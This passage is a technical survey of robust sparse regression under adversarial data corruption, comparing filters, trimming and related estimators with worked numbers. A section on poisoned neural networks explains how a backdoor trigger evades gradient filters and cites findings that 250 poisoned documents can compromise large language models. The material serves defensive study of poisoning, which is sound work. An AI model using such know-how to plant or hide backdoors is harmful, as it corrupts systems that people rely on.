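Reducing weights in proportion to the scores is deterministic and has the same average effect as deleting rows at random. The high cut-off ensures that forged rows lose about log(1/ε) times as much weight as clean rows, so the clean rows lose at most a share of order ε/log(1/ε) in total. Even if the most extreme clean rows lose this weight, the mean shifts by only order ε.

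Once the average norm is small enough, the algorithm separates the inputs in the r blocks from the rest. The blocks contain about k²r inputs, or 300 of the 10,000 in the running example. On the rest, the weighted average is accurate to order ε, because any remaining sparse direction has less excess variance than the weakest block. On the 300, the algorithm uses fresh rows and a mean estimator that does not require sparsity. This estimator needs about 300/ε² = 120,000 rows.

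About k² log d / ε² rows are enough to estimate a sparse normal mean with error of order ε, without a logarithmic factor. This error bound requires Huber contamination, because fast algorithms probably can't avoid a factor of √log(1/ε) under ε-corruption.

### Regression through rows with similar responses

The 2024 paper also reaches an error of order σε for sparse regression, without using gradient samples in its final step. Among clean rows with the same response y = a, the inputs are normal with the sparse mean aβ*/(σ² + ‖β*‖²), a fact that Liu and Novikov's lower bound also uses. Filters for normal means can therefore estimate the coefficients from such rows.

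The covariance within a slice is I − β*β*ᵀ/(σ² + ‖β*‖²), so the variance along β* is 0.09 instead of 1 in the running example. A filter designed for variance 1 would fail to detect up to 0.91 of added variance there. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore start with a good estimate β̂ from the ellipsoid-based loop of Liu and colleagues and replace each response y with y − xᵀβ̂. The new coefficients β* − β̂ have length of order σε log(1/ε), or 0.15 in the example, and the variance along them is 0.98.

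No two rows have exactly the same response, so the algorithm keeps the rows whose new response is within s/log(1/ε) of a, where s is the standard deviation of the new responses. In the example this distance is 0.33, and the mean of the inputs changes across it by about 0.33 × 0.15 = 0.05, which is no more than ε. The algorithm estimates the mean of the kept inputs, multiplies it by s²/a and adds the result to β̂.

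The algorithm draws a at random between −s and s. If the adversary knew a in advance, it could give every forged row a response inside the interval and raise the forged share there from 5% to more than 18%. With a random a, the share averages about 7% at worst. When a is near zero, multiplying by s²/a magnifies the error. One draw in ten falls within 0.1s of zero, where the factor exceeds 10, so the theorem guarantees success only with probability 0.9.

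The table lists what each filter's proof covers. The row counts and errors omit constants, and the row counts also omit logarithms of 1/ε.

| Filter | Proved for | Corruption | Error | Rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random deletion | regression gradients | ε-corruption | σ√ε, up to logarithms | k² log d / ε per step |
| linear and quadratic tests | normal means, covariance I | ε-corruption | ε√log(1/ε) | k² log d / ε² |
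| fast certificates | light-tailed means, covariance I | ε-corruption | ε, up to logarithms | k² log d / ε² |
| fast certificates | means with bounded covariance | ε-corruption | √ε | k⁴ log d / ε |
| several matrices at once | normal means, covariance I | Huber | ε | k² log d / ε² |
| several matrices on a slice of responses | regression, normal inputs with covariance I | Huber | σε | k² log d / ε² |

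The last result shows what is possible in polynomial time more than what is practical. The initial estimate comes from the ellipsoid method, which is too slow at this size, and computing it multiplies the number of rows required by a factor of order log(‖β*‖/(εσ)). The constants in the proof are also large. The cut-off for the scores is 200 log(1/ε), or about 600 at ε = 0.05, although the combined score of a clean row has a standard deviation of only about 2.4. With that cut-off, the algorithm would allow an excess variance of more than 10 before reducing any weights. The method removes a factor of √log(1/ε), which is 1.7 at ε = 0.05 and 2.6 at ε = 0.001.

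The randomised filter might supply the initial estimate instead. Its error of σ√ε would leave the variance along β* − β̂ within about ε of 1. To keep the mean of the inputs nearly constant, the interval would have to shrink from 0.33 to about 0.22 on either side, which would require about 1.5 times as many rows. Diakonikolas and colleagues do not work out this variant, which would still need the relaxation for the initial estimate.

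## When the covariance is unknown or the model is not linear

The ellipsoid method and the most accurate filters assume that the inputs are independent with variance 1. Real inputs are usually correlated in ways the analyst doesn't know, and many responses, such as yes-or-no answers, don't follow a linear model. In both cases some guarantees still hold, but they allow larger errors or require many more rows.

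### What correlated inputs break

For normal inputs with covariance matrix Σ, write Δ = β − β* for the current error. The population gradient is G = ΣΔ, and a clean gradient sample has covariance

(ΔᵀΣΔ + σ²) Σ + GGᵀ.

The ellipsoid method subtracts this matrix in every call of its oracle, so it cannot run without Σ.

The gradient may also stop being sparse. Suppose every off-diagonal entry of Σ is 0.002 or −0.002 at random. The eigenvalues then lie between about 0.6 and 1.4, so the inputs are still well-conditioned. But at β = 0 in the running example, each of the 9,990 irrelevant inputs now has a gradient entry of about 0.006. Each entry is far too small to estimate from a few thousand rows, yet together they have a length of 0.63, a fifth of the length of the other ten. Failing to estimate them matters less than their combined length suggests, because a hard-thresholding step uses the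 gradient only through sparse vectors. However, the convergence theorem of Liu and colleagues requires a small error over all coordinates together.

The difficulty remains even when Σ is known, because multiplying the inputs by Σ^(−1/2) to make them independent also turns the coefficient vector into Σ^(1/2)β*, which is generally dense.

### Covariances with few non-zero entries

Liu and colleagues make the gradient sparse by assuming that each row and column of Σ has at most r non-zero entries, in unknown positions. The gradient combines at most k' + k columns of Σ, so it has at most r(k' + k) non-zero coordinates. Their randomised filter needs only an upper bound on the clean variance, so it works as before with r(k' + k) as its sparsity limit. With about r²k² log d / ε fresh rows per step, the final error is of order σ√ε, up to logarithms.

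Moderate correlation increases the number of rows needed. Suppose each input has a correlation of 0.25 with each of its two neighbours, so that r = 3 and κ is about 3. The factor r² alone raises the requirement from 18,400 rows per step to 166,000. The theorem also treats κ as a constant, but the loop keeps k' = κ²k = 90 coordinates instead of 10. Together, these two effects raise the sparsity limit from 20 to 300. The number of rows grows with the square of this limit, so each step needs about 4.1 million.

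### Filtering the inputs once

Pensia, Jog and Loh (2021), in *Robust regression with covariate filtering*, filter the input vectors before any fitting, then run a classical estimator such as Huber regression on the remaining rows. This avoids estimating the gradient robustly at every step. They study the non-sparse problem, with p inputs and more rows than inputs.

This works because the two steps limit different parts of a forged row. The Huber loss clips the residual at a threshold τ, so one row can push the gradient along a direction v by at most τ|vᵀx|. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a fraction ε of forged rows pushes the average by at most

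τ√(εV),

where V is the variance that these rows contribute along v. The careful adversary's rows have vᵀx of about ±8.9, so V is 4 and the push is up to 0.45τ. A filter that reduces V to 1 limits it to 0.22τ.

If Σ is unknown but its eigenvalues all lie between 1/2 and 2, Pensia and colleagues prove an error bound of order σ√ε from about p log p rows, plus the usual sampling error. For independent normal inputs with variance 1, the corruption term improves to ε√log(1/ε). They also analyse least trimmed squares, which is quick to compute, and least absolute deviations, which has no parameter to tune. Both have weaker error bounds, but a final round of robust mean estimation largely fixes this.

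Sasai and Fujisawa (2022), in *Outlier Robust and Sparse Estimation of Linear Regression Coefficients*, use the same idea for sparse regression. When Σ is known, their method has three steps:

1. Choose capped row weights that make the weighted covariance of the inputs exceed Σ as little as possible, as measured by the semidefinite relaxation.
2. Round each weight down to 0 if it is below 1/(2n), and set it to 1/n otherwise.
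3. Minimise the Huber loss with a lasso penalty over the rows that remain.

The error is of order σε√log(1/ε) with about k² log(d/k) / ε² rows, or 276,000 in the running example. The method has no gradient loop, so it doesn't need fresh rows for each step. The noise only needs to have finite variance.

When Σ is unknown, they prove an error of order

σ(√(k log(d/k) / n) + √ε)

as long as n is at least of order k² log(d/k), which is 690 here. The sampling term falls to the level of √ε at about 1,400 rows, compared with the filter's 18,400 rows per gradient step for the same error. The proof requires light-tailed inputs but not a sparse Σ.

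Σ does not even need to be invertible. Sasai and Fujisawa replace the smallest eigenvalue with a restricted eigenvalue condition, which applies only to vectors that have most of their weight on a few coordinates. For example, if an analyst subtracts from each row the average of its 10,000 inputs, the inputs always sum to zero, so Σ has an eigenvalue of 0 in the direction that weights them all equally. No vector concentrated on ten inputs is close to that direction, so the condition still holds. It fails if one input is an exact copy of another, because it is then impossible to tell from any data which of the two has the non-zero coefficient.

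### Inputs with heavy tails

Heavy-tailed inputs contain uncorrupted values so large that a few of them dominate an average. Capping each entry at some limit reduces their influence, but it changes x without changing y, so the capped rows no longer follow the linear model.

*Robust and Sparse Estimation of Linear Regression Coefficients with Heavy-tailed Noises* (Sasai, 2022) considers heavy tails in both the inputs and the noise. According to Liu and Novikov, its method sets the cap high enough to preserve the linear relation, so the cap must grow with the coefficients. The required number of rows is of order k² + ‖β*‖₁⁴/k², up to logarithms, where ‖β*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute coefficients. In the running example both terms are 100, but if the ten coefficients were 10 instead of 1, the second would be a million.

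Liu and Novikov avoid this by letting the cap break the relation in a few rows and counting those rows as corrupted. Only the k inputs that the response depends on matter. If every input has variance 1 and the cap is 20, then by Chebyshev's inequality a given input exceeds the cap in at most 0.25% of rows. With k = 10, at most 2.5% of rows therefore have a capped value among the relevant inputs, whatever the size of the coefficients. The estimator must then handle 7.5% corruption instead of 5%, and its error is still of order σ√ε.

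Their assumptions about the noise are also mild. It must be independent of the inputs, and at least 1% of its values must be at most σ in absolute value. Even Cauchy noise, which has no mean, satisfies this.

### Why √ε is hard to beat

When Σ is unknown, an adversary can hide errors much larger than the floor of order σε. Suppose the clean inputs have variance 1/2 along some direction v, the true coefficient along v is 0.34, and the noise has variance 1. In each forged row, the input along v and the response are either 3.24 and −1 or −3.24 and 1. Over the whole table, the input then has variance 1 along v and no correlation with the response. An analyst who knows that the clean variance is 1/2 can tell that the data are corrupted, but one who doesn't know Σ sees an ordinary input with no effect.

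The forgery does raise the average fourth power along v to 6.2, compared with 3 for a normal variable with variance 1. But if v is spread over k inputs, the average product of any four of them shifts by only about 1/k² of this excess. Distinguishing that shift from sampling error of about 1/√n takes on the order of k⁴ rows.

Liu and Novikov prove a lower bound that matches this count. They consider normal inputs whose covariance eigenvalues all lie between 1/2 and 1. With at most k^3.99 samples, a statistical query algorithm needs superpolynomially many queries to reduce the error to a tiny constant times √ε. When the covariance is known to be the identity, about k² samples, up to factors of log d and 1/ε, are enough for an error of order σε.

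They also give an algorithm whose error shrinks faster than √ε. It replaces the Cauchy–Schwarz step in the argument above with Hölder's inequality, which bounds the push of the forged rows by ε^(3/4) times a factor that depends on fourth moments. The filter therefore has to limit the fourth moment along every sparse direction. With about k⁴ log d / ε³ rows, which is 740 million in the running example, the error is of order σε^(3/4), or 0.11. For inputs with lighter tails, such as normal ones, about 100,000 rows might be enough if only one power of log d is necessary. The computation would still be infeasible, because the relaxation for fourth moments optimises over an array with d⁴ = 10¹⁶ entries.

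### The same problem without sparsity

Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart first found this kind of gap for dense coefficient vectors in *Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression* (2018). When Σ is the identity, their algorithm reaches an error of order σε log(1/ε) from about d/ε² rows, or 4 million for d = 10,000 and ε = 0.05. When Σ is unknown, it reaches the same error by first estimating Σ from about d²/ε² additional rows, or 40 billion, which don't need responses.

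They also prove that a statistical query algorithm cannot achieve error far below √ε unless it makes exponentially many queries or uses queries so precise that answering one takes about d² samples. Regression depth needs only about d/ε² samples even when Σ is unknown, but no one can compute it for problems of this size.

With fewer than d² rows, fast algorithms also do worse when Σ is badly conditioned. If Σ is scaled so that its largest eigenvalue is 1, a robust gradient estimate near β* has an error of about √ε‖Δ‖, while the true gradient can be as short as ‖Δ‖/κ. The relative error can therefore reach √ε κ. The usual proof for gradient descent works only if this is below 1, which at ε = 0.05 means κ below about 4.5.

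The algorithm of Adil and colleagues extends the range to κ of order 1/ε, or 20 here, by measuring errors in the predictions instead of the coefficients. Its error is of order σ√(εκ), and for a given κ and ε its running time is nearly proportional to the size of the table. It uses about d/ε⁴ rows, while an earlier method with the same error needed at least d²/ε³. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, that is about 1.6 billion rows, compared with at least 800 billion.

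Some limit on κ may be unavoidable with so few rows. Adil and colleagues study tests that compute a low-degree polynomial of the data, a common stand-in for fast algorithms. They show that when εκ is large, these tests need about min(dε²κ², d²ε²) rows to distinguish a corrupted linear relation from pure noise. With fewer rows, fast algorithms probably can't do much better than guessing that all coefficients are zero. With d = 10,000, ε = 0.05 and κ = 100, the bound is about 250,000 rows, or 25 per input.

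Their companion bound implies that statistical query algorithms need about d² samples, divided by √κ and a factor exponential in 1/ε, to get error below σ√(εκ). If the constant in the exponent is 1, this factor is about 5 × 10⁸ at ε = 0.05, which exceeds d². The bound is therefore informative only for much larger d or larger ε.

### Yes-or-no responses

In a generalised linear model, the expected response is a function f of xᵀβ*. Logistic regression is the best-known example and models a response that is either 1 or −1. For standard normal inputs, Stein's lemma gives

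E[yx] = E[f′(xᵀβ*)] β*.

The average of yx is therefore a multiple of β* and has the same zeros, so the one-shot estimator of Du and colleagues can still recover the direction of β*.

The length of β* is much harder to recover than its direction. In a logistic version of the running example, with the same ten coefficients of 1, the multiplier is 0.22, so the mean of yx has length 0.70. If a robust estimate of this mean is off by 0.05, the direction is wrong by at most about 4 degrees. But the length of the mean approaches a limit of 0.80 as the coefficients grow, so coefficient vectors of very different lengths give similar means. With an error of 0.05, the estimate is consistent with any ‖β*‖ between about 2.4 and 4.8, while the true value is 3.2.

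Gradient steps can in principle correct the length. The gradient sample is x(f(xᵀβ) − y), and by the same lemma its clean mean has at most k' + k non-zero coordinates, so a filter for sparse means can still estimate it. But the logistic loss flattens as predictions approach 0 or 1. Its curvature along β* in this example is about ten times smaller at β* than at β = 0, so an error in the gradient causes a much larger error in the coefficients. The convergence proof for squared loss doesn't cover this case. Liu, Li and Caramanis proved in 2019 that trimmed gradients work for more general losses, but only if ε is at most of order 1/√k.

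### Filtering after the fit

Sever, a method that Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues published in 2018, applies a filter to almost any model that an analyst can train by minimising a loss. It works as follows:

1. Fit the model to all remaining rows, ignoring the possibility of forgeries.
2. Compute each row's gradient at the fitted parameters, and subtract the average.
3. Filter the rows along the direction in which these gradients vary most, and refit.

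The filter runs only after each complete fit, so the analyst can use existing training software unchanged.

For example, when Sever uses plain least squares on unlimited data from the careful adversary, the forged rows have ordinary residuals of about 5 after the first fit. But their gradients all lie about 45 units out along one line, where clean gradients have a standard deviation of 3.5. The forged gradients account for 86% of the variance along that line, so most of the rows that Sever deletes are forged.

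The same procedure fails with 2,000 rows and 10,000 inputs because least squares then fits every row exactly, including the forged ones. Every gradient is zero, so the filter cannot detect the forged rows. Sever also searches all directions instead of only sparse ones. Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart note that it needs a sample size at least quadratic in the dimension, and Pensia and colleagues call its error rate for linear regression suboptimal.

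### Learning decisions from logged data

Offline reinforcement learning computes a strategy, called a policy, from records of past decisions, without collecting new data. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where rewards and transitions between situations depend linearly on d features, of which only s matter. An adversary may corrupt a fraction ε of the recorded episodes.

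The algorithm uses sparse regression to estimate how good an action is. It regresses the observed reward plus the estimated value of the next state on the features. The robust sparse regression method that Tran and colleagues use for this step can be replaced, so a better one would directly improve their results.

Logged data may cover only the situations that a good policy encounters, so the algorithm has to be pessimistic about everything else. The standard method, least-squares value iteration, subtracts a penalty for uncertainty at every situation and action. Because the s relevant features are unknown, the penalty has to allow for the worst set of 2s features, which makes it too large for a useful guarantee. Tran and colleagues instead alternate between evaluating a fixed policy and improving it, which requires pessimism only about the policy's total value from the starting point.

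For episodes of H steps with data that cover the best policy well, the loss in total reward is then at most of order H³√(sε). This bound relies on a regression method that is too slow in practice. With a fast method, √ε in the bound becomes ε^(1/4), and one step of the policy evaluation still has no known polynomial-time solution.

The bound is mainly of theoretical interest. When each step's reward is at most 1, no policy can lose more than H, so the bound is informative only if it is below H. With H = 10 and s = 10, H³√(sε) is below H only if ε is less than 1 in 100,000. With the fast regression method, ε must be less than about 1 in 10 billion.

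### Data from a single time series

All the results so far assume that clean rows are independent. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi (2026), in *RobustLDS*, estimate a sparse matrix A from one sequence of T states of a linear dynamical system, some of them corrupted. Each state of the system is A times the previous state, plus noise. Each state is also the response in one row and the input in the next, so one corrupted state corrupts two rows.

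Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi first drop every row that contains an unusually large value. They then fit A by least squares with a separate correction vector for each time step and a penalty that keeps most of these corrections at zero, much like the lasso form of Huber regression. They explain that they do not use an iterative filter or learned weights because the dependence between rows would invalidate the proofs for those methods.

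For an n × n matrix with k non-zero entries and a corrupted fraction ε, the error is of order √(k/T) + √(nε), ignoring logarithms. Unlike the bounds for sparse regression, this bound grows with the dimension n. With n = 50 and ε = 0.1, the second term is 2.2. They expect the true dependence to be on ε, as it is for independent rows, instead of √ε. The adversary is weaker than under ε-corruption, since it has to choose which time steps to corrupt without seeing the data.

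The simulations used n = 50, k = 150, sequences of up to 800 states, and large outliers at random times. At ε = 0.1, the most accurate method was one that alternates between estimating A and choosing which states to trust. This method is not the one in the theorem and has no error guarantee.

### Poisoned neural networks

Analysts can also filter the gradients or internal representations of a neural network, but no comparable guarantee exists. The proofs for sparse regression rely on a known limit on the spread of clean gradients, and on the fact that a small gradient error means a small error in β. Clean text comes from many sources, some of them rare, so a small group of genuine documents can look just like a group of forgeries. A neural network's loss is also not convex, so parameters with a nearly correct gradient can still be far from the desired ones.

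Backdoors are a further problem, even in a linear model. Suppose the running example has an additional input, the trigger, that is 0 in every clean row, and the adversary forges 250 rows in which the trigger is 1 and the response is 100. If there are enough clean rows to determine the other coefficients, least squares gives the trigger a coefficient of about 100, and adding more clean rows does not change it. Predictions on clean data stay almost perfect.

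More clean data even makes the forged rows harder to detect. Near β*, each forged row has a gradient of about −100 on the trigger. In a table of 100,000 rows, this gives the trigger coordinate a variance of 25, and the filter starts deleting rows. In a table of 10 million rows, the same forged rows give a variance of only 0.25, less than that of an ordinary clean input, so the filter leaves them in.

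Hard thresholding still protects the sparse estimate, because the average gradient on the trigger is then only 0.0025 and the ten coordinates it keeps are all true inputs. A neural network is not limited to ten inputs, so it can learn the trigger along with everything else.

The experiments by Souly and colleagues are consistent with this. 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise the largest language model, even though it trained on 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The share of poisoned documents in each training batch and the number of batches containing any also made little difference.

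Work on poisoning has usually described attacks by the percentage of data that is poisoned. Souly and colleagues point out that earlier studies of pretraining assumed the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, and *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) records the amount of poison in each attack as a percentage.

ε-corruption is also defined by a fraction. For 250 forged rows, ε is 250/n, so error bounds such as σε and σ√ε shrink towards zero as the clean data grow. These bounds remain correct for a regression model whose clean inputs vary in every sparse direction. They do not apply to the trigger, along which the clean inputs have no variance at all. Against a backdoor, the number of documents an attacker can insert is therefore more informative than their share of the data.

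## Choosing, tuning and testing an estimator

The table compares the main methods on the running example. It omits constants and, for trimming, a log(nd) factor in the error. The proofs for the last two methods cover only sparse means, so they give no guarantee when the methods are applied to gradient samples.

| Method | Corruption tolerated | Error | Rows per gradient step | Work per gradient step | What the analyst must know |
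|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| trimmed gradients | 1/(√k log(nd)), about 2% | ε√k = 0.16 | log d / ε² = 3,700 | one sort per input | k, an upper bound on ε |
| ellipsoid method | a small constant | ε = 0.05 | k² log d / ε² = 368,000 | about n² relaxations | k, ε, σ, Σ |
| random-deletion filter | a small constant | √ε = 0.22 | k² log d / ε = 18,400 | up to 1.5εn relaxations | k, a rough bound on the clean variance |
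| filter with linear and quadratic tests | a small constant | ε√log(1/ε) = 0.09 | k² log d / ε² = 368,000 | one covariance matrix per pass | k, ε, Σ |
| reweighting by gradient descent | a small constant | ε√log(1/ε) = 0.09 | k² log d / ε² = 368,000 | one covariance matrix per descent step | k, ε, Σ, the stability level δ |

### Which method to pick

If the adversary can forge only the responses, the Huber loss with a lasso penalty reaches an error of order σε, so none of these methods is necessary. If it can forge whole rows, the practical choice is usually between trimming and the random-deletion filter, because the ellipsoid method takes too long.

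In the running example, trimming has a bound of 0.16 and the filter has a bound of 0.22. The two are equal when ε√k = √ε, or k = 1/ε, so the filter's bound is smaller only with more than 20 non-zero coefficients at ε = 0.05, and more than 100 at ε = 0.01.

The filter also needs many rows to improve on trimming. With n rows per step, its error is of order √(k² log d / n) or √ε, whichever is larger. This is below trimming's ε√k only if n exceeds k log d / ε², which is 368,000 rows per step for k = 100. With 100,000 rows and k = 100, the bound is 0.96 for the filter and 0.50 for trimming. In the running example with 2,000 rows, sampling error alone is about 0.68 for the filter and 0.21 for trimming, so trimming is the better choice, even though its proof doesn't cover corruption as high as 5%.

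The crossover at k = 20 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The attack on trimming described earlier causes an error of 0.54, which is 3.4 times the figure in the table. At a threshold of 4.5σ², forged rows that pass the filter can shift a gradient estimate by 0.43, which is 1.9 times the filter's figure in the table. Scaling the two bounds by these factors moves the crossover to about k = 6. Taking the factor log(nd) literally would put the filter ahead at every k.

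Trimming can also serve as a first stage. Liu and colleagues proved in their 2019 paper that if every non-zero coefficient is larger than a multiple of the error bound, the largest coordinates of the trimmed estimate correspond exactly to the true inputs. In the running example the coefficients are 1, and the attack lowers them only to 0.83. The analyst could then run a robust regression without sparsity on those ten inputs, using fresh rows. For independent inputs, this second stage needs about k/ε² = 4,000 rows for an error of order σε. The row count grows with k rather than k² because the first stage has already found the inputs, which is possible only when no coefficient is small.

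More recent methods do not change these choices. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi describe a 2026 sparse regression method based on a bi-convex optimisation problem. Its error is of order √(kε), which would be 0.71 here.

### Setting the threshold

Trimming removes a fixed share of the values, so it needs a bound on ε but no noise level. The random-deletion filter deletes rows until the variance is low enough, so it needs a noise level instead.

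The median absolute residual at the current β, divided by 0.6745, gives a scale s for the threshold even when the inputs are correlated. The square of s estimates ΔᵀΣΔ + σ², where Δ = β − β*. The clean gradient samples then have variance at most 2s² times the largest eigenvalue of Σ in any direction, so the analyst needs a bound on that eigenvalue but not the full Σ. In the running example at β = 0, s² is about 11 and the bound is 22, close to the true maximum of 21. The analyst has to recompute s in every round because it falls from 3.3 to about 1 as β approaches β*, and a threshold left at its first value would let forged rows through in the later rounds.

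Sampling noise also raises the variance, and a threshold that ignores it can ruin the estimate. Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, tested filters for estimating a mean without assuming sparsity, using 500 points in 500 dimensions with 10% of the points corrupted. The standard filter stops when the largest variance is below 1 + 3ε log(1/ε), which is 1.69 here. But with as many dimensions as points, even clean data have a largest variance of about 4, so the filter kept deleting clean points. Its final error was 13.5, compared with 2.5 for the plain average. A second filter with the same threshold had an error of 20.8, about the same as estimating the mean from a single clean point.

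They replaced the threshold with

(1 + √(d/n) + t/√n)²,

where t = 10 makes false alarms very rare. This is 6.0 in their example, and the errors fell to 1.07 and 1.04. Averaging only the 450 clean points would give about 1.05.

The sparse relaxation has the same problem on a smaller scale. With 2,000 clean normal rows, a sparsity limit of 20 and a true variance of 1, sampling noise alone raises its value to at least about 1.5. For clean gradient samples near β*, which have heavier tails, the value is at least about 1.9σ². A threshold of 4.5σ² leaves room for this noise, but even for normal data the noise exceeds the ellipsoid method's tolerance of 0.05σ² until there are about 200,000 rows.

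To set the threshold, the analyst can simulate perhaps 20 tables of the same size with normal inputs and normal residuals of standard deviation s, compute the relaxation's value for each, and choose a threshold somewhat above the largest value. Lowering the threshold from 4.5σ² to 2.5σ² reduces the largest shift that 5% of forged rows can hide from 0.43σ to 0.29σ. But it also reduces the forged rows' share of the score when the filter is about to stop, from 75% to 59%, so the filter deletes more clean rows.

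Setting the threshold too high is safer than setting it too low. Anderson and Phillips found that a robust scale estimate from an earlier algorithm was often too small on difficult corruptions, which made the filters fail catastrophically. They used the ordinary, non-robust variance instead. Outliers can inflate it, but removing the most distant points first limits the inflation.

### When ε is unknown

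Most of the other methods take ε as an input, but analysts rarely know it. If the value is too small, the guarantee fails, and if it is too large, the error bound grows. *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, 2022) gives a general method for handling unknown ε that increases the error bound by at most a factor of about 3.

Suppose an estimator has error at most f(b) whenever its input b is at least the true ε, and f grows with b. The analyst runs it on a grid of values of b and picks the smallest b whose estimate is within f(b) + f(c) of the estimate for every larger c on the grid.

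Take trimming in the running example, with f(b) = b√k and a true ε of 0.04. The inputs 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 are large enough, so their estimates are within 0.63, 0.32 and 0.16 of β*, and any two of them differ by at most the sum of their bounds. The input 0.025 is too small, so its bound of 0.08 may not hold and its estimate could be anywhere. The rule rejects this estimate if it is more than 0.08 + 0.16 = 0.24 from the estimate for 0.05. If it passes, its error is at most 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.40.

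A grid that halves b from 0.4 down to 0.005 needs only eight runs, while one with steps of 10% needs 47. Jain and colleagues also show that a rule that looks for a point within f(b) of all the estimates at once reduces the factor from 3 to 2, and that no rule can do better. This rule takes more computation. *Distribution Learnability and Robustness* (2024) later used their result to show that, for many distribution-learning problems, knowing the corruption level does not change what can be learned.

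Jain and colleagues left regression as an extension. Their argument uses only distances between estimates, so it also applies to coefficient vectors. However, the analyst needs numerical values for f, including its constant and σ. Published theorems rarely give the constant, so the analyst would have to measure it by simulation.

The method generally needs a bound on either ε or σ, as does any estimator for arbitrary distributions. Suppose 90% of the observed values are 0 and 10% are 21. The adversary may have forged the 10%, in which case the true distribution is always 0 and σ = 0. Or nothing may be forged, in which case ε = 0 and the mean is 2.1. An error bound of order σ√ε is zero in both cases, so the estimate would have to equal both 0 and 2.1, which is impossible.

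Regression with normal noise avoids this example because the scale of the residuals can be estimated from the middle of their distribution. Even if the adversary has replaced 20% of the rows, s² lies between 0.33 and 2.4 times the true value. The grid method can also choose the sparsity k, since overestimating k is safe but setting it too high weakens the guarantee. Choosing k and ε together brings back the two-parameter problem, and the simplest solution is to fix a generous ε and search over k.

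### Published simulations

Liu and colleagues first tested their filter on gradient estimation alone. They drew noiseless gradient samples with a k-sparse mean G, varying k from 4 to 8 and d from 500 to 2,000, with ε at 10%, 15% or 20%. They scaled the number of rows with k² log d / ε. The squared error divided by ε‖G‖² stayed nearly constant over 15 trials, as their theorem predicts. But the forged gradients were perpendicular to G and only as long as G, while clean gradient samples are about √d times as long. Even without a filter, such forgeries cause a squared error of only 2ε²‖G‖², so the test is better evidence for the predicted sample size than for the filter's resistance to attack.

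Liu and colleagues tested regression with d = 500, k = 5, coefficients of ±1 and normal inputs. The forged rows had random inputs A of ±1 and responses −Aβ*, as if the true coefficients had the opposite sign. These rows have the same typical length as clean ones, and their responses look ordinary. The loop ran on the whole table, without splitting it into batches. The error fell at a steady rate, then levelled off at a value that depended on ε and the noise. Without noise, it fell to machine precision.

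In a calculation with unlimited data, ε = 0.1 and noise variance 0.1, the forged rows account for only about a fifth of the variance along β* at β = 0, so a filter with a threshold of 4.5 times the largest clean variance accepts the average. The resulting step gives coefficients of ±0.8. The clean rows then have small residuals and the forged rows large ones, so the forged rows account for about 90% of the variance and the filter starts deleting them in the second round. Without noise, the contrast between clean and forged rows grows in every round, because only the clean gradients shrink to zero.

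However, this attack is mild. Least squares, which the plots don't include as a baseline, would also end at ±0.8, with the right inputs and an error of 0.45. The careful adversary of the earlier sections uses half as many forged rows to make least squares choose ten wrong inputs.

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with covariance exp(−(i − j)²) between inputs i and j, without giving the filter this covariance. Neighbouring inputs have a correlation of 0.37, and κ is about 5.9. Convergence was nearly the same.

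The filter was also much faster in practice than worst-case calculations suggest. In slides from 2020, Liu and colleagues report that at ε = 0.1 it took up to about 20 seconds for 10,000 rows and 500 inputs, and up to about a minute for 1,000 rows and 4,000 inputs. They used a specialised solver for sparse PCA instead of a general one.

Diakonikolas and colleagues ran more demanding tests of their 2019 filter, but only for estimating sparse means. They compared the full filter with its linear test alone, a filter that ignores sparsity, removing points with extreme coordinates, and RANSAC, which averages random halves of the data and keeps the average with the most points around it. The benchmark was an "oracle" that knew which points were clean. Each result is the median of ten trials.

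| Forged points | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 added to every coordinate | The full filter matched the oracle. The filter without sparsity did too, but needed more samples. RANSAC and the removal of extreme coordinates got worse as k grew. |
| half shifted by 1 on k inputs, half with extra variance on all other inputs | The full filter nearly matched the oracle. The linear test alone had an error of order ε√k, even with many samples. |
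| the most extreme points on one side of a sparse direction, moved to the other side | The full filter had at most twice the oracle's error. The gap remained however many samples there were. |

The quadratic test defeats the second attack by detecting the covariances between the k shifted inputs. In these experiments, the number of samples needed grew roughly in proportion to k, slower than the k² in the theorem.

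With k = 10, 300 inputs and 50 samples, the full filter took 0.015 seconds on a laptop-class processor, while the first relaxation of the ellipsoid method alone took 10 seconds. Anderson and Phillips found a similar spread in running times among methods that don't assume sparsity. On 500 points in 500 dimensions, a filter took 0.2 seconds, reweighting by gradient descent took 82 seconds, and a method based on semidefinite programming took about 20 minutes. The three methods' errors were between 1.07 and 1.17.

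Both filter papers use synthetic data with normal inputs, known sparse coefficients and forged points that were fixed in advance, not adjusted to the filter's threshold. A simple check on length would remove some of the forged points and expose the rest of the attack. Adding 2 to each of 300 coordinates more than doubles a point's length, and the points with extra variance are about 40% longer than clean ones.

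Real data give only indirect evidence. The 2019 trimming paper estimated which of 452 US stocks are directly related by regressing each stock on the others, using 1,257 daily closing prices. Stocks from the same sector clustered more clearly in its results than in those of the non-robust method, but the true relationships are unknown. Anderson and Phillips tested mean estimators on embeddings from language and image models, which are not normally distributed. Their modified filters often, but not always, improved on the plain average.

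For data with heavy tails but no forged rows, the trimming paper suggests splitting the gradient samples into about 4.5 log d blocks, averaging each block and taking the median of the averages in each coordinate. Averaged over 50 trials, this method did as well on log-normal data as the lasso does on normal data. It offers little protection against an adversary, because with d = 10,000 there are 45 blocks, and 100 forged rows are enough to put at least two in each.

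### A test with planted forgeries

An analyst can test an estimator on a table where the answer is known. The procedure is as follows:

1. Keep the real inputs, or simulate inputs with similar correlations. Choose a sparse β* and generate the responses from it.
2. Run the estimator without any forged rows. Record the certificate value λ* in each round and the number of deletions, which should be close to zero.
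3. Plant forged rows of ordinary length along a sparse direction, and check that their entries, lengths and responses pass the usual screening.
4. Repeat with ε between 0 and 15%, giving the estimator first the correct ε and then a wrong one.
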